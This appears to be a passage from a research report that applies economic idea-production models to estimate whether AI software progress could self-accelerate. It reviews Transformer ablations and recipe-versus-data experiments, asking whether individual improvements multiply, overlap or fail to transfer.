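Long before anyone applied their equations to AI, economists studied overlap between ideas to explain why the number of researchers can rise for decades while the growth rate stays flat. The exponents λ and β in the takeoff models come from that work, where "overlap" can mean three things. First, two teams may do the same work at the same time, as when two labs develop nearly the same optimizer in the same year. Second, the easiest ideas may run out. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from web data, an easy gain that AI researchers have already made. Third, a new idea may replace an old one, so only the improvement over the old one counts. A training run normally uses one main optimizer, so if a lab's current optimizer already halves the compute needed, replacing it with one that cuts the original amount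 to a third gains only 1.5x.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995) argued that this prediction, which other earlier growth models shared, conflicts with the record of industrialized economies. In his modified version, long-run growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows rather than on its size.

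Economists call the effect behind λ "stepping on toes". For instance, firms in a patent race run parallel programs, hoping to finish first, and most of that work produces nothing new.

β is harder to interpret because it combines two opposing effects. Past ideas can make new ones easier to find ("standing on shoulders") or harder to find ("fishing out"). The exponent on A in Jones's equation, 1 − β, is positive if the first effect is stronger. Suppose β is 0.5. When A has risen from 1 to 100, a team of fixed size adds ten times as much to A each year as it did at the start, but its percentage growth rate has fallen to a tenth. Past ideas are helping, just not enough to keep growth constant. So a β above 0 doesn't show that the easy ideas are gone, and only a β above 1 means that fishing out dominates.

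### Measuring research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to sustain growth. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so they calculate productivity by dividing the growth rate by that number. They found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms.

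Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, or growth of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out self-sustaining progress. An 18-fold increase in research over a little more than 40 years is growth of 6% to 7% a year. Dividing chip density's 35% annual growth by that gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of research still produced about five doublings of density. The fall in productivity shows only that β is above 0, whereas acceleration depends on whether β is smaller than λ.

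For the US economy as a whole, the same kind of calculation gives a very different answer. The output measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital don't explain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used Bloom and colleagues' data and found that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%. That puts r at about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported when they assumed that λ is 1.

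Erdil and colleagues then tried to estimate λ and β separately, and failed. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. The 67 years of data carried about as much information for telling the two exponents apart as three independent observations. The data couldn't even rule out a λ of 0, which would mean the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Anyone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the estimate of r, but the data don't show how much of the shortfall comes from duplicated work and how much from ideas getting harder to find.

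Some of the measured decline in research productivity may have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages. If a growing field hires people who are less productive than those already there, research productivity falls even when the supply of good ideas is unchanged. Critics have also argued that the results depend on which researchers one counts, especially for Moore's law.

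### When only the best idea counts

Jones's 1995 equation describes how fast technology improves but doesn't define an idea, so replacement needs a different model. Kortum (1997) developed one in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* to explain why research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. He treated each idea as a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible production techniques. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an idea earns a patent only if it beats the best existing technique for the same product, and otherwise has no value.

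Breakthroughs then become rarer for a purely statistical reason. If researchers have made *n* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/*n*, just as the chance that today is the hottest of *n* days is 1/*n* in an unchanging climate. A field that has tried 1,000 ideas and tries 100 more a year can expect a record every ten years. Once it has tried 10,000, it needs to try 1,000 a year to keep that pace. This explains how a growing research workforce can produce a constant flow of patents even if researchers never duplicate each other's work.

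The size of each record depends on how common exceptionally good ideas are, which is described by the upper tail of the distribution. Suppose each idea is a complete method of training a model, and a lab uses the most efficient one it has found. The efficiency of the best of *n* ideas is roughly the level that a single idea has a 1/*n* chance of exceeding.

- With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding efficiency *x* is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = ln *n*. Doubling the number of ideas adds about 0.69 to the best one, however good it already is.
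- With a Pareto tail, the chance is x^(−a), where a higher *a* means fewer exceptional ideas. The best is then n^(1/a). If *a* is 2, doubling the number of ideas always makes the best one about 41% better.

The last column of the table shows what happens if no idea replaces another and each one multiplies efficiency by 1.01.

| Ideas tried | Best idea, exponential tail | Best idea, Pareto tail (*a* = 2) | All ideas multiply, 1% each |
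|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 | about 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | about 10^43 |

With the exponential tail, each tenfold increase in ideas adds 2.3 to the best idea's value, which is a gain of 2x at first, then 1.5x, then 1.33x. With the Pareto tail, each tenfold increase multiplies the best idea's value by about 3.2. The values in the last column start below both and then become absurdly large. Ten thousand improvements of 1% each can't all multiply in full, so in a field that publishes thousands of papers a year, most ideas must replace others, overlap with them, or turn out to be worth nothing in practice.

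If each unit of research produces one draw, the Pareto case fits Jones's equation exactly, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to *a*, so the return to research, r, is 1/*a*. An r above 1 requires *a* to be below 1, and a Pareto distribution with such a heavy tail has an infinite average. For the exponential tail, r equals 1/ln *n*, which is about 0.14 after 1,000 ideas and keeps falling. If AI software were one slot that a single best idea could fill, a software intelligence explosion would need a very unusual distribution of ideas.

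But AI software combines many components, such as an optimizer, an attention mechanism and a way of filtering data. Suppose there are five such components, only the best idea for each counts, and *a* is 4. Doubling research on every component makes each one about 19% better. If the five gains multiply, the whole system becomes about 2.4 times as efficient, and r is 1.25. If they overlap completely, so that only one of them counts, r is 0.25. So r can be above 1 even when new ideas replace old ones within each component, provided there are enough components whose gains combine.

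### New ideas as combinations of old ones

Components can also recombine. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Every new variety is a possible parent for others, so the number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of plants. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to process new ideas into usable form than by the supply of them.

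Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined this picture with Kortum's. In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe has a random productivity. Most are useless, and the economy uses the best one.

The number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for a thin tail. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes and twenty allow about a million. With an exponential tail, the best recipe improves from about 6.9 to 13.9. Doubling the ingredients therefore doubles the best result, whereas doubling the number of recipes would add only 0.69. Exponential growth in ingredients then produces exponential growth in productivity, so Jones doesn't need Kortum's assumption of a Pareto tail.

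The result still depends on the tail of the productivity distribution. If productivity is normally distributed, doubling the number of ingredients multiplies the best recipe's productivity by only about 1.4. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, the growth rate rises without limit. With a Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail than the normal, exponential growth in ingredients gives only linear growth in productivity. No one has observed the productivity of untried recipes, so past records are a weak guide to which distribution is right.

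The two theories make different predictions about patents. A constant flow of large breakthroughs sustains growth in Kortum's model, whereas the breakthroughs in Jones's are small in percentage terms and their number has to keep rising. Jones finds that annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. Kortum had found a flat trend in domestic patents, though he noted that including foreign inventors' American patents would have shown a clear rise. The longer record favors Jones's model, although a change in how readily inventors apply for patents could produce the same pattern.

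Jones's model assumes that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the productivity of every recipe it makes possible. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 means evaluating about a million more recipes, and an AI lab would have to train a model for each one. If experimental compute limits how many recipes a lab can test, doubling that compute only doubles the number of draws, and with an exponential tail, gains again grow with the logarithm of that number. Labs do better than this when theory or small experiments let them discard bad combinations without testing them. How much better is an empirical question, essentially the one Weitzman raises about processing.

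### Estimates for software fields

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. For four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two (four years for reinforcement learning). They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Since one growth rate can't determine the parameters of Jones's equation, they started with a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it.

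| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimization) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has the weakest evidence. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual two years for Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. SAT solvers have a higher r than computer vision mainly because their research community grew more slowly. The figures imply that the number of authors grew by less than 10% a year for SAT solvers and by roughly 90% a year for computer vision. Narrow counts of researchers in a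 new field tend to grow very fast because they start near zero, so a broader count would have given computer vision a higher r.

Much better data exist for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers rate successive versions of the whole program, so the ratings already reflect any overlap between their changes. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 ratings into efficiency gains and used the number of tests (batches of test games) completed each day as the research input. The best fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. The standard error on r was 0.15, so the data don't exclude an r of 1.

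Dividing the growth rates would have been badly misleading here. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its research input by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This method is reliable when both series have settled into steady exponential growth, and Stockfish's had not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Several estimates of r used in takeoff models come from dividing growth rates this way.

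Erdil and colleagues acknowledged that their results for the four data-poor fields mean little if the model is wrong. In 2025, Anson Ho, one of the three, and Parker Whitfill made a stronger case against relying on such estimates. Their first objection was to the data used to measure research input. Language models depend on residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision research, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind their progress. Counting all computer vision papers would include a lot of work that contributed nothing. The output data were also inadequate, because an average growth rate can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

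They also object to the equation itself. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could increase it by orders of magnitude within a few years. With any positive λ, the equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This is a good reason to distrust the equation's account of the first weeks after automation. It matters less for r as a summary of past progress. The larger problem there is that the ranges in the table include values both above and below 1 for three of the four fields.

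### Technologies that help one another

So far each field has had its own r, as though it advanced independently of the others. In 2026 Tom Davidson and co-authors developed a general theory of growth in which several technologies feed into one another, and applied it to AI. Tadepalli describes AI in their model as one sector in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the theory, draw such a system as a network of arrows, each with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength.

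When a system has several loops that start and end at software efficiency, their strengths add. The simplest case has two loops. Existing software directly affects the search for better software, with strength 1 − β, and it also makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. Progress accelerates if their combined strength is above 1. If β is 0.4, the direct loop contributes 0.6, so the loop through AI must contribute more than 0.4 for progress to accelerate.

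The same reasoning applies to two technologies that would each stall alone. Suppose one is training methods and the other is tools for running experiments, both with a β of 1. If tools that are 1% better speed up research on training methods by 2%, the extra speed lasts until the methods are 2% better, because β is 1. If methods that are 1% better speed up research on tools by 0.6%, that 2% improvement supports tools that are 1.2% better. This is more than the initial 1%, so growth accelerates even though methods have a weak effect on tools research. If that effect were 0.4% instead, tools would improve by only 0.8% and growth would fade.

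An estimate of r for either technology alone would miss this, and so would a sum or an average of the two. However, a forecaster can count only the loops that exist in the scenario. Some loops in an economy-wide model run through factories, investment and new chips, and these are missing from a software intelligence explosion, which holds hardware fixed. AI, chips and investment could therefore accelerate together even if software would stall when improving alone.

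### Which overlaps λ and β already include

λ includes work that researchers duplicate at the same time. β includes the loss of easy ideas, the replacement of old ideas by better ones, and partial redundancy between improvements that a lab uses together. It is a net figure, so ideas that make later ideas easier to find or more valuable reduce it.

Estimates of λ and β from whole systems therefore need no further discount for these overlaps. But constant exponents can't represent overlap that gets worse, as it does when only the best idea counts and the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail.

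For a given r, the split between λ and β has little effect on whether progress eventually accelerates, but a large effect on how a takeoff begins. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is 1.2, and a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress 100 times as fast. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.33, r is still 1.2, but the same increase makes progress only about six times as fast.

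## Experiments that remove one improvement at a time

Whole-system estimates of β include past overlap between improvements, but they can't show how large it was. To measure it, researchers have to remove improvements from a system. Gundlach and colleagues did this in a small language model by putting older components back one at a time, measuring how much extra compute each version needed, and then putting several back at once.

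### Taking apart a small Transformer

The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gundlach and colleagues trained it on about 72 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, or 20 per parameter.

The experiments compared versions by the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures, in nats, how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. That is poor by current standards, but it was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

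Changing a component can change the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A version trained at the wrong rate would look worse than it is, so Gundlach and colleagues tried three rates for each version (about 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01) and tested more extreme rates if the middle one wasn't the best.

| Component | Newer choice | Older choice | Gain from the newer choice |
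|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (applied inside each layer) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Position of normalization | Before each block (pre-norm) | After each block (post-norm) | 1.87x |
| Type of normalization | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Optimizer | AdamW | SGD | 1.67x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Inverse square root | Under 1.05x |

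None of these gains reaches 2x, and some would probably differ in another setting. For example, Gundlach and colleagues expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on text length, and they used passages of only 128 tokens.

The description of the activation test is also inconsistent. The starting model uses GeLU according to one appendix but SwiGLU according to a table. If the appendix is right, 1.17x is the gain from adding SwiGLU, not the loss from removing it. The other gains contribute more to the total.

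### The predicted and measured totals

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer with an older activation function, word-order encoding, normalization (type and position) and learning-rate schedule. The Retro model kept AdamW, so the comparison excludes the optimizer's 1.67x gain. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33x.

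They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of language network. They multiplied the same four gains by the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Retro Transformer, which predicted a total gain of 21.7x. The measured gain was 7.9x.

The gap between the predicted 21.7x and the measured 7.9x is mostly the same shortfall already seen in the four components, where the prediction was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Both larger totals include a step worth about 6x, from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, which nobody broke into parts (21.7 / 3.55 = 6.1 and 7.9 / 1.33 = 5.9). The measured total is 0.37 times the prediction for the four components and 0.36 times the prediction with the LSTM step included. The experiment therefore supplies one piece of evidence about interactions, from four changes to a Transformer.

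That evidence depends heavily on how one measures the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues got 1.33x by training both Transformers at a range of sizes and fitting a scaling curve to the best loss at each amount of compute. They add in a footnote that comparing individual training runs would give 2.7x.

| Source of the combined gain | Gain | Interaction ratio | Share of the predicted gain, in logarithms |
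|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scaling curves | 1.33x | 0.37 | 22.5% |
| Individual training runs | 2.7x | 0.76 | 78% |

With the fitted curves, more than three quarters of the predicted doublings disappear. With the individual runs, more than three quarters remain.

The 2.7x figure seems the fairer comparison because it comes from individual runs, as the component gains do. The 1.33x figure comes from curves fitted only to runs of at least 10^16 arithmetic operations. The Transformers reach a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend both curves well below the data behind them. However, the curves combine many runs, so one bad run affects them less.

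### Noise and tuning

If 2.7x is right, small errors could explain the whole shortfall. Overstating each of the four gains by 7% would raise their product from 2.7x to 3.55x. If 1.33x is right, each gain would have to be overstated by about 28%.

Random variation between runs is probably too small to do this. Near the threshold, the fitted curve for the modern Transformer implies that a loss difference of 0.03 nats corresponds to about 10% of compute. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) repeated training runs of a larger model, which uses about 51 million parameters at a time, and found that the loss typically varied by about 0.004 nats. Variation of that size would change a gain by only 1% or 2%, although a smaller model's loss could vary more.

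Tuning can have much larger effects. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the best loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. But other researchers have almost closed the gap between SGD and Adam with the right settings, so the 1.67x for AdamW may partly measure how much easier AdamW is to tune.

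For the other components, imperfect tuning probably exaggerates the separate gains. When researchers put back one older part, they retune only the learning rate and leave most other settings at values that suit the modern model. The older part may therefore look worse than it is because the rest of the system wasn't adjusted to it. The Retro Transformer had a more thorough search, with eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, though each trial used only 5% of the usual data. With enough tuning, the predicted 3.55x might shrink.

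### Why the result points to complements

Gundlach and colleagues found that the product of the individual losses exceeded the true total. Because they removed parts from the modern system, this suggests that the improvements complement each other rather than overlap, which fits their comparison with a Model T engine in a modern car. The result is therefore a reason not to multiply the losses from removing parts, but it gives no reason to expect a new improvement to be worth less in a system that already has the others.

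Adding the same four parts one at a time to the Retro Transformer would test this. A simple model predicts what should happen. Suppose each part has a value of its own, measured in doublings of efficiency, and each pair of parts has a bonus (or a penalty, if they overlap) that appears only when both are present. Then

- adding each part alone and summing the results counts every part's own value and none of the pair bonuses;
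- installing everything gives the own values plus each pair bonus once;
- removing each part alone and summing the losses counts each pair bonus twice, because either partner's removal eliminates it.

The true total is therefore halfway between the two sums. Equivalently, the product of the factors measured by adding parts equals the square of the true total factor divided by the product of the factors measured by removing them. The rule for two parts thus holds for any number of parts, as long as they interact only in pairs.

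If the true total gain is 2.7x, multiplying the gains from adding each of the four changes to the old model separately should give 2.7²/3.55, or about 2.1x, which averages about 1.2x per change. If the true total is 1.33x, the product should be about 0.5x, so the changes, added one at a time, would on balance halve the old model's efficiency.

A product of 0.5x is possible. A modern engine might also do badly in a Model T, if each car's parts work well together but mixtures of the two work badly. But 0.5x is a strong prediction, and researchers could check it with a few small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues finished their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, graphics chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, but they report only experiments that remove improvements.

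In ablations of other systems, the losses from removing components one at a time sometimes add up to more than the loss from removing them all, and sometimes to less. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper about training one language model under the guidance of another, reports individual losses that add up to 18.5 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, while removing all the components lowers the score by only 6.7. As with the small Transformer, the components appear to strengthen one another.

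*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports the reverse pattern for a model that labels land use in images. Removing each of four components separately lowers the accuracy score by amounts that total 0.028, less than a third of the 0.093 by which the full model beats a baseline. The researchers conclude that the components have overlapping roles, so the others compensate when one is missing. However, they never trained a model with all four removed, so some of the 0.093 may come from other differences between the full model and the baseline. They also ran each version only once.

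### Adding parts to an older system

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added three improvements to a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an older design, first one at a time and then all at once. The improvements were layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which rearranges a Transformer's calculations to spend less time moving data within the chip. The team trained each version for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps each improved version needed to match the final loss of the unimproved one.

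| Parameters | Layer normalization | Rotary encoding | FlashAttention | Product | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 million | 1.84x | 1.87x | 1.06x | 3.65x | 3.48x |
| About 110 million | 1.42x | 1.35x | 1.00x | 1.92x | 1.80x |

The interaction ratios are 0.95 and 0.94. Because these are additions, ratios slightly below 1 suggest a small overlap. On a log scale, the smaller model gets 96% of the predicted gain and the larger one gets 90%.

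Even this small overlap may not be real. FlashAttention makes each step faster without changing what the model learns in that step, so its gain in steps should be 1x. The 1.06x in the smaller model is therefore probably noise. Leaving it out lowers the product to 3.43x, slightly below the measured 3.48x.

The figures for the larger model are less reliable. Sanderson and colleagues list a gain of 0.96x there for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, even though it reached a lower final loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54). By their definition, a version that reaches the baseline's loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1.

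Rotary encoding and normalization appear in both studies, but the results can't be combined into one two-way test. Gundlach and colleagues moved normalization within the model, whereas Sanderson and colleagues added it, and the studies also differed in design, data and loss targets. If the parts interacted in the same way in both studies, the 2.7x figure would imply a ratio of about 1.3 for additions. Sanderson and colleagues found no ratio close to that. Their result also makes a product of 0.5x from additions harder to believe, since each change helped on its own.

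Josephson (2025), a co-author, notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the team measured only pretraining loss and kept the data fixed. The experiments therefore don't show whether the gains would still multiply almost perfectly in post-training, or when cleaner data and a better architecture fix the same weakness.

A change can also help an old system and do nothing in a newer one. Sengupta reduced a plain Transformer's loss by 0.019 nats by adding a gate that controls how much of the attention mechanism's output passes on. The gate gave no benefit on average across models with various combinations of four other changes. One or more of those changes apparently made the gate redundant or interfered with it, but the average doesn't show which.

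In *Primer* (2021), a Google team used automated search to find a better Transformer. They then added each of its changes to a standard model and removed each from the finished one, at about 35 million parameters and in two codebases. Only three changes helped in every test: a new activation function, a modified form of attention, and a wider projection inside each layer. The wider projection was not useful in larger models.

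With only those last two changes, a model of 110 million parameters was 1.71 times as efficient as the standard one, compared with 1.68 times for the complete set. The remaining changes added nothing once these two were in place. Their benefits may overlap with those of the two, or they may never have helped at all. *Primer* reports the two-way tests as changes in prediction quality, which don't multiply the way compute savings do.

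*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) examines Rainbow, a reinforcement learning system for playing games that adds six improvements to an earlier system, DQN. The study added each improvement to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, on four simple control tasks and five miniature Atari games. Using all six gave the best results overall. But one improvement, which predicts the whole range of possible scores instead of the average, sometimes hurt DQN when added alone, and removing it sometimes helped Rainbow. Because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others, no single factor could represent its effect in a model that multiplies gains together.

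The same study shows how much an untuned baseline can distort a comparison. When Obando-Ceron and Castro replaced DQN's usual error measure with plain squared error, DQN did much better on every small task they tried. On some tasks it beat the full Rainbow system.

### Improvements that fail to transfer

All these comparisons start with improvements that help in at least one system, but many published improvements don't help in another. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes one at a time, mostly in a Transformer with about 223 million parameters. They used the same code throughout and, with a few exceptions, the same settings. Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement.

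Most of the changes that did help either were small (such as RMSNorm and SwiGLU), made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code for mistakes, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

An improvement may fail in a new codebase because it depends on details of the original system that complement it but weren't reported. It may also overlap with improvements the new system already has. The baseline in this study already had pre-norm and a newer way of encoding word order, which left less to gain from other fixes for the same weaknesses. Or the original gain may have been an artifact of a poorly tuned baseline. Testing each change once in a new system can't distinguish these explanations.

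Keeping the settings fixed also puts new changes at a disadvantage, as it does old parts in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Narang and colleagues examined this with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried beat their first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.27, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer. Tuning closed more than half of the gap, but few researchers would do that much tuning for every idea they test.

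For anyone who multiplies published gains, failures to transfer can matter more than interactions. If 40 papers each report a gain of 1.1x, the product is 45x. If only five of those gains hold up in a new system, the total is 1.6x, even if the five multiply perfectly.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer variants in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They judged each variant by its average score on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to measure noise. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two variants clearly beat the baseline.

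One of the two, HybridNorm, normalizes after part of each layer instead of before it. In a deeper model with 3 billion parameters and the same settings, training broke down in all three attempts. In the 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, switching fully to post-norm only raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. An ablation at the larger size might find an unlimited efficiency gain from normalizing before each block, since the model without it would never reach the target.

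Zhao and colleagues also tested a few pairs of improvements. In the smaller model, QK-Norm, which normalizes the signals that attention compares, raised the average score by 0.5 percentage points. Selective attention, which learns to give less weight to distracting tokens, raised it by 0.4, but the two together raised it by only 0.2. In the larger model, QK-Norm added 1.4 points, selective attention 1.1, and the pair 1.2. Repeated runs of the smaller baseline typically varied by 0.2 points, so either result could partly be chance, but at both sizes the pair scored lower than QK-Norm alone. Both techniques change how attention weighs tokens, so overlap is a natural explanation.

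## Experiments that combine several improvements

Zhao and colleagues needed four versions of one model to find that QK-Norm and selective attention together scored lower than QK-Norm alone: one with neither technique, one with each, and one with both. This is a small crossed experiment, meaning one that tests every combination of the options under study. The options can also be whole families of improvement, such as model designs and training data, in which case the results form a grid with a row for each design and a column for each data set. If the two families don't interact, moving from an old design to a new one changes the result by the same amount in every column. An ablation can't check this, because it only compares the finished system with versions that have one improvement removed.

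### Seven model recipes on seven data sets

In September 2026, researchers published a crossed experiment on pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other settings) and one public corpus of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

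They trained a model for each of the 49 combinations, using about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per model, and scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They also trained models at five compute budgets, up to 10^19 operations, to see how much compute each recipe or corpus needed to reach a given score. At each budget, they varied the model's size to find which size made the best use of the compute.

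At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The researchers describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is the ratio of the two factors. The gap is smaller when measured in doublings, with 3.6 from data and 1.9 from recipes. The researchers conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because the separate effects of recipe and data explain 88% of the variance in the results.

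### What the 88% refers to

The researchers modeled each of the 49 test scores as an average plus one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. This formula accounts for 88% of the variance in the scores, but that figure doesn't measure compute savings. The other 12% is a mixture of interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination had only one training run.

Improvements can overlap substantially even when a formula without an interaction explains 88% of the variance. This happens with the two overlapping text filters from the start of this report. The efficiency gains of the four filter systems are 0, 1, 1 and 1.32 doublings. The best formula without an interaction explains 88% of the variance in those numbers, even though the filters together give 2.5x instead of the predicted 4x. For the two complements, which together give 3x instead of 1.44x, such a formula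 explains 82%. Most of the variance in a grid like this comes from the difference between having improvements and not having them, so even a large interaction can account for only a small share.

Even if the score gains from separate improvements add perfectly, the compute savings might not multiply. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 2 points to a model's score. A recipe that adds 4 points then saves 4x compute, a corpus that adds 6 points saves 8x, and the two together add 10 points and save 32x, which is the product of the separate savings. This works only if a doubling adds 2 points at every level of performance and for every recipe and corpus. If a doubling adds more points as models improve, the 10 points save less than 32x.

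### An interaction ratio from the yearly rates

The same experiment allows a more direct test. The researchers report yearly efficiency growth for recipes, for data, and for the two together. They measured the joint rate by comparing the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus, rather than by multiplying the other two rates.

| Improvement | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
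|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Data | 1.51x | 12x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | 44x |
| Measured together | 1.57x | about 15x |

The interaction ratio is about 15/44, or 0.34. On a log scale, the joint gain amounts to 71% of the predicted doublings. Even the low ends of the ranges for the two separate gains predict a joint gain of 26x, above the 20x at the high end of the measured range. Those ranges cover one standard deviation, and the researchers expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger, since they could tune only a little. So the scores in the grid roughly add, while the compute gains fall well short of multiplying.

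It is harder to say whether this is overlap. If 12x of the 15x comes from data, only 1.25x is left for the recipe, so the new recipe would be worth 3.7x on one corpus and 1.25x on the other. If the 3.7x was measured on the old corpus, the recipe helps less with better data, and the two are substitutes. If it was measured on the new corpus, the recipe helps more with better data, and they are complements. The researchers don't specify which corpus they held fixed.

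Differences in scale could also produce a ratio below 1. The 3.7x figure applies at 10^19 operations. A system that already has the better data reaches the same score with one-twelfth as many operations, and recipe improvements may help less in such a small run.

### Noise, scale and the case for data

Some results in the grid look odd. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, although it predicted held-out text better. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, presumably because such text helps little with simple multiple-choice questions. Training with the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile, which is an interaction between a recipe and a corpus.

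The researchers also warn that tests on small models may exaggerate the value of data. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its data matters a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Such tests may also understate the value of recipes, because much of the work on them went into making large training runs possible by preventing crashes, instability and memory shortages that don't occur in small runs. The experiment also left out gains in inference, tokenization (how text is split into tokens) and the handling of long texts. For these reasons, its joint rate of 1.57x a year is about half the usual estimate of 3x.

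The size of the corpora hardly mattered here either. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText is large enough to supply. A run with ten times the compute would need about 18 billion. It would have to repeat OpenWebText, which would give the newer corpora a further advantage.

Beren Millidge had already argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, draws on that argument. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to larger training sets aimed more closely at the skills that benchmarks test. He argued from experience and offered no measurements, but he proposed a test much like the later grid, with old and new recipes trained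 on old and new data, and predicted that the data would matter more.

Millidge's account also suggests that better data and reinforcement learning help more in combination than the sum of their separate gains, an effect that wouldn't show up in a pretraining grid. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Millidge thinks it began to work well partly because better data had made base models good enough to earn some reward.

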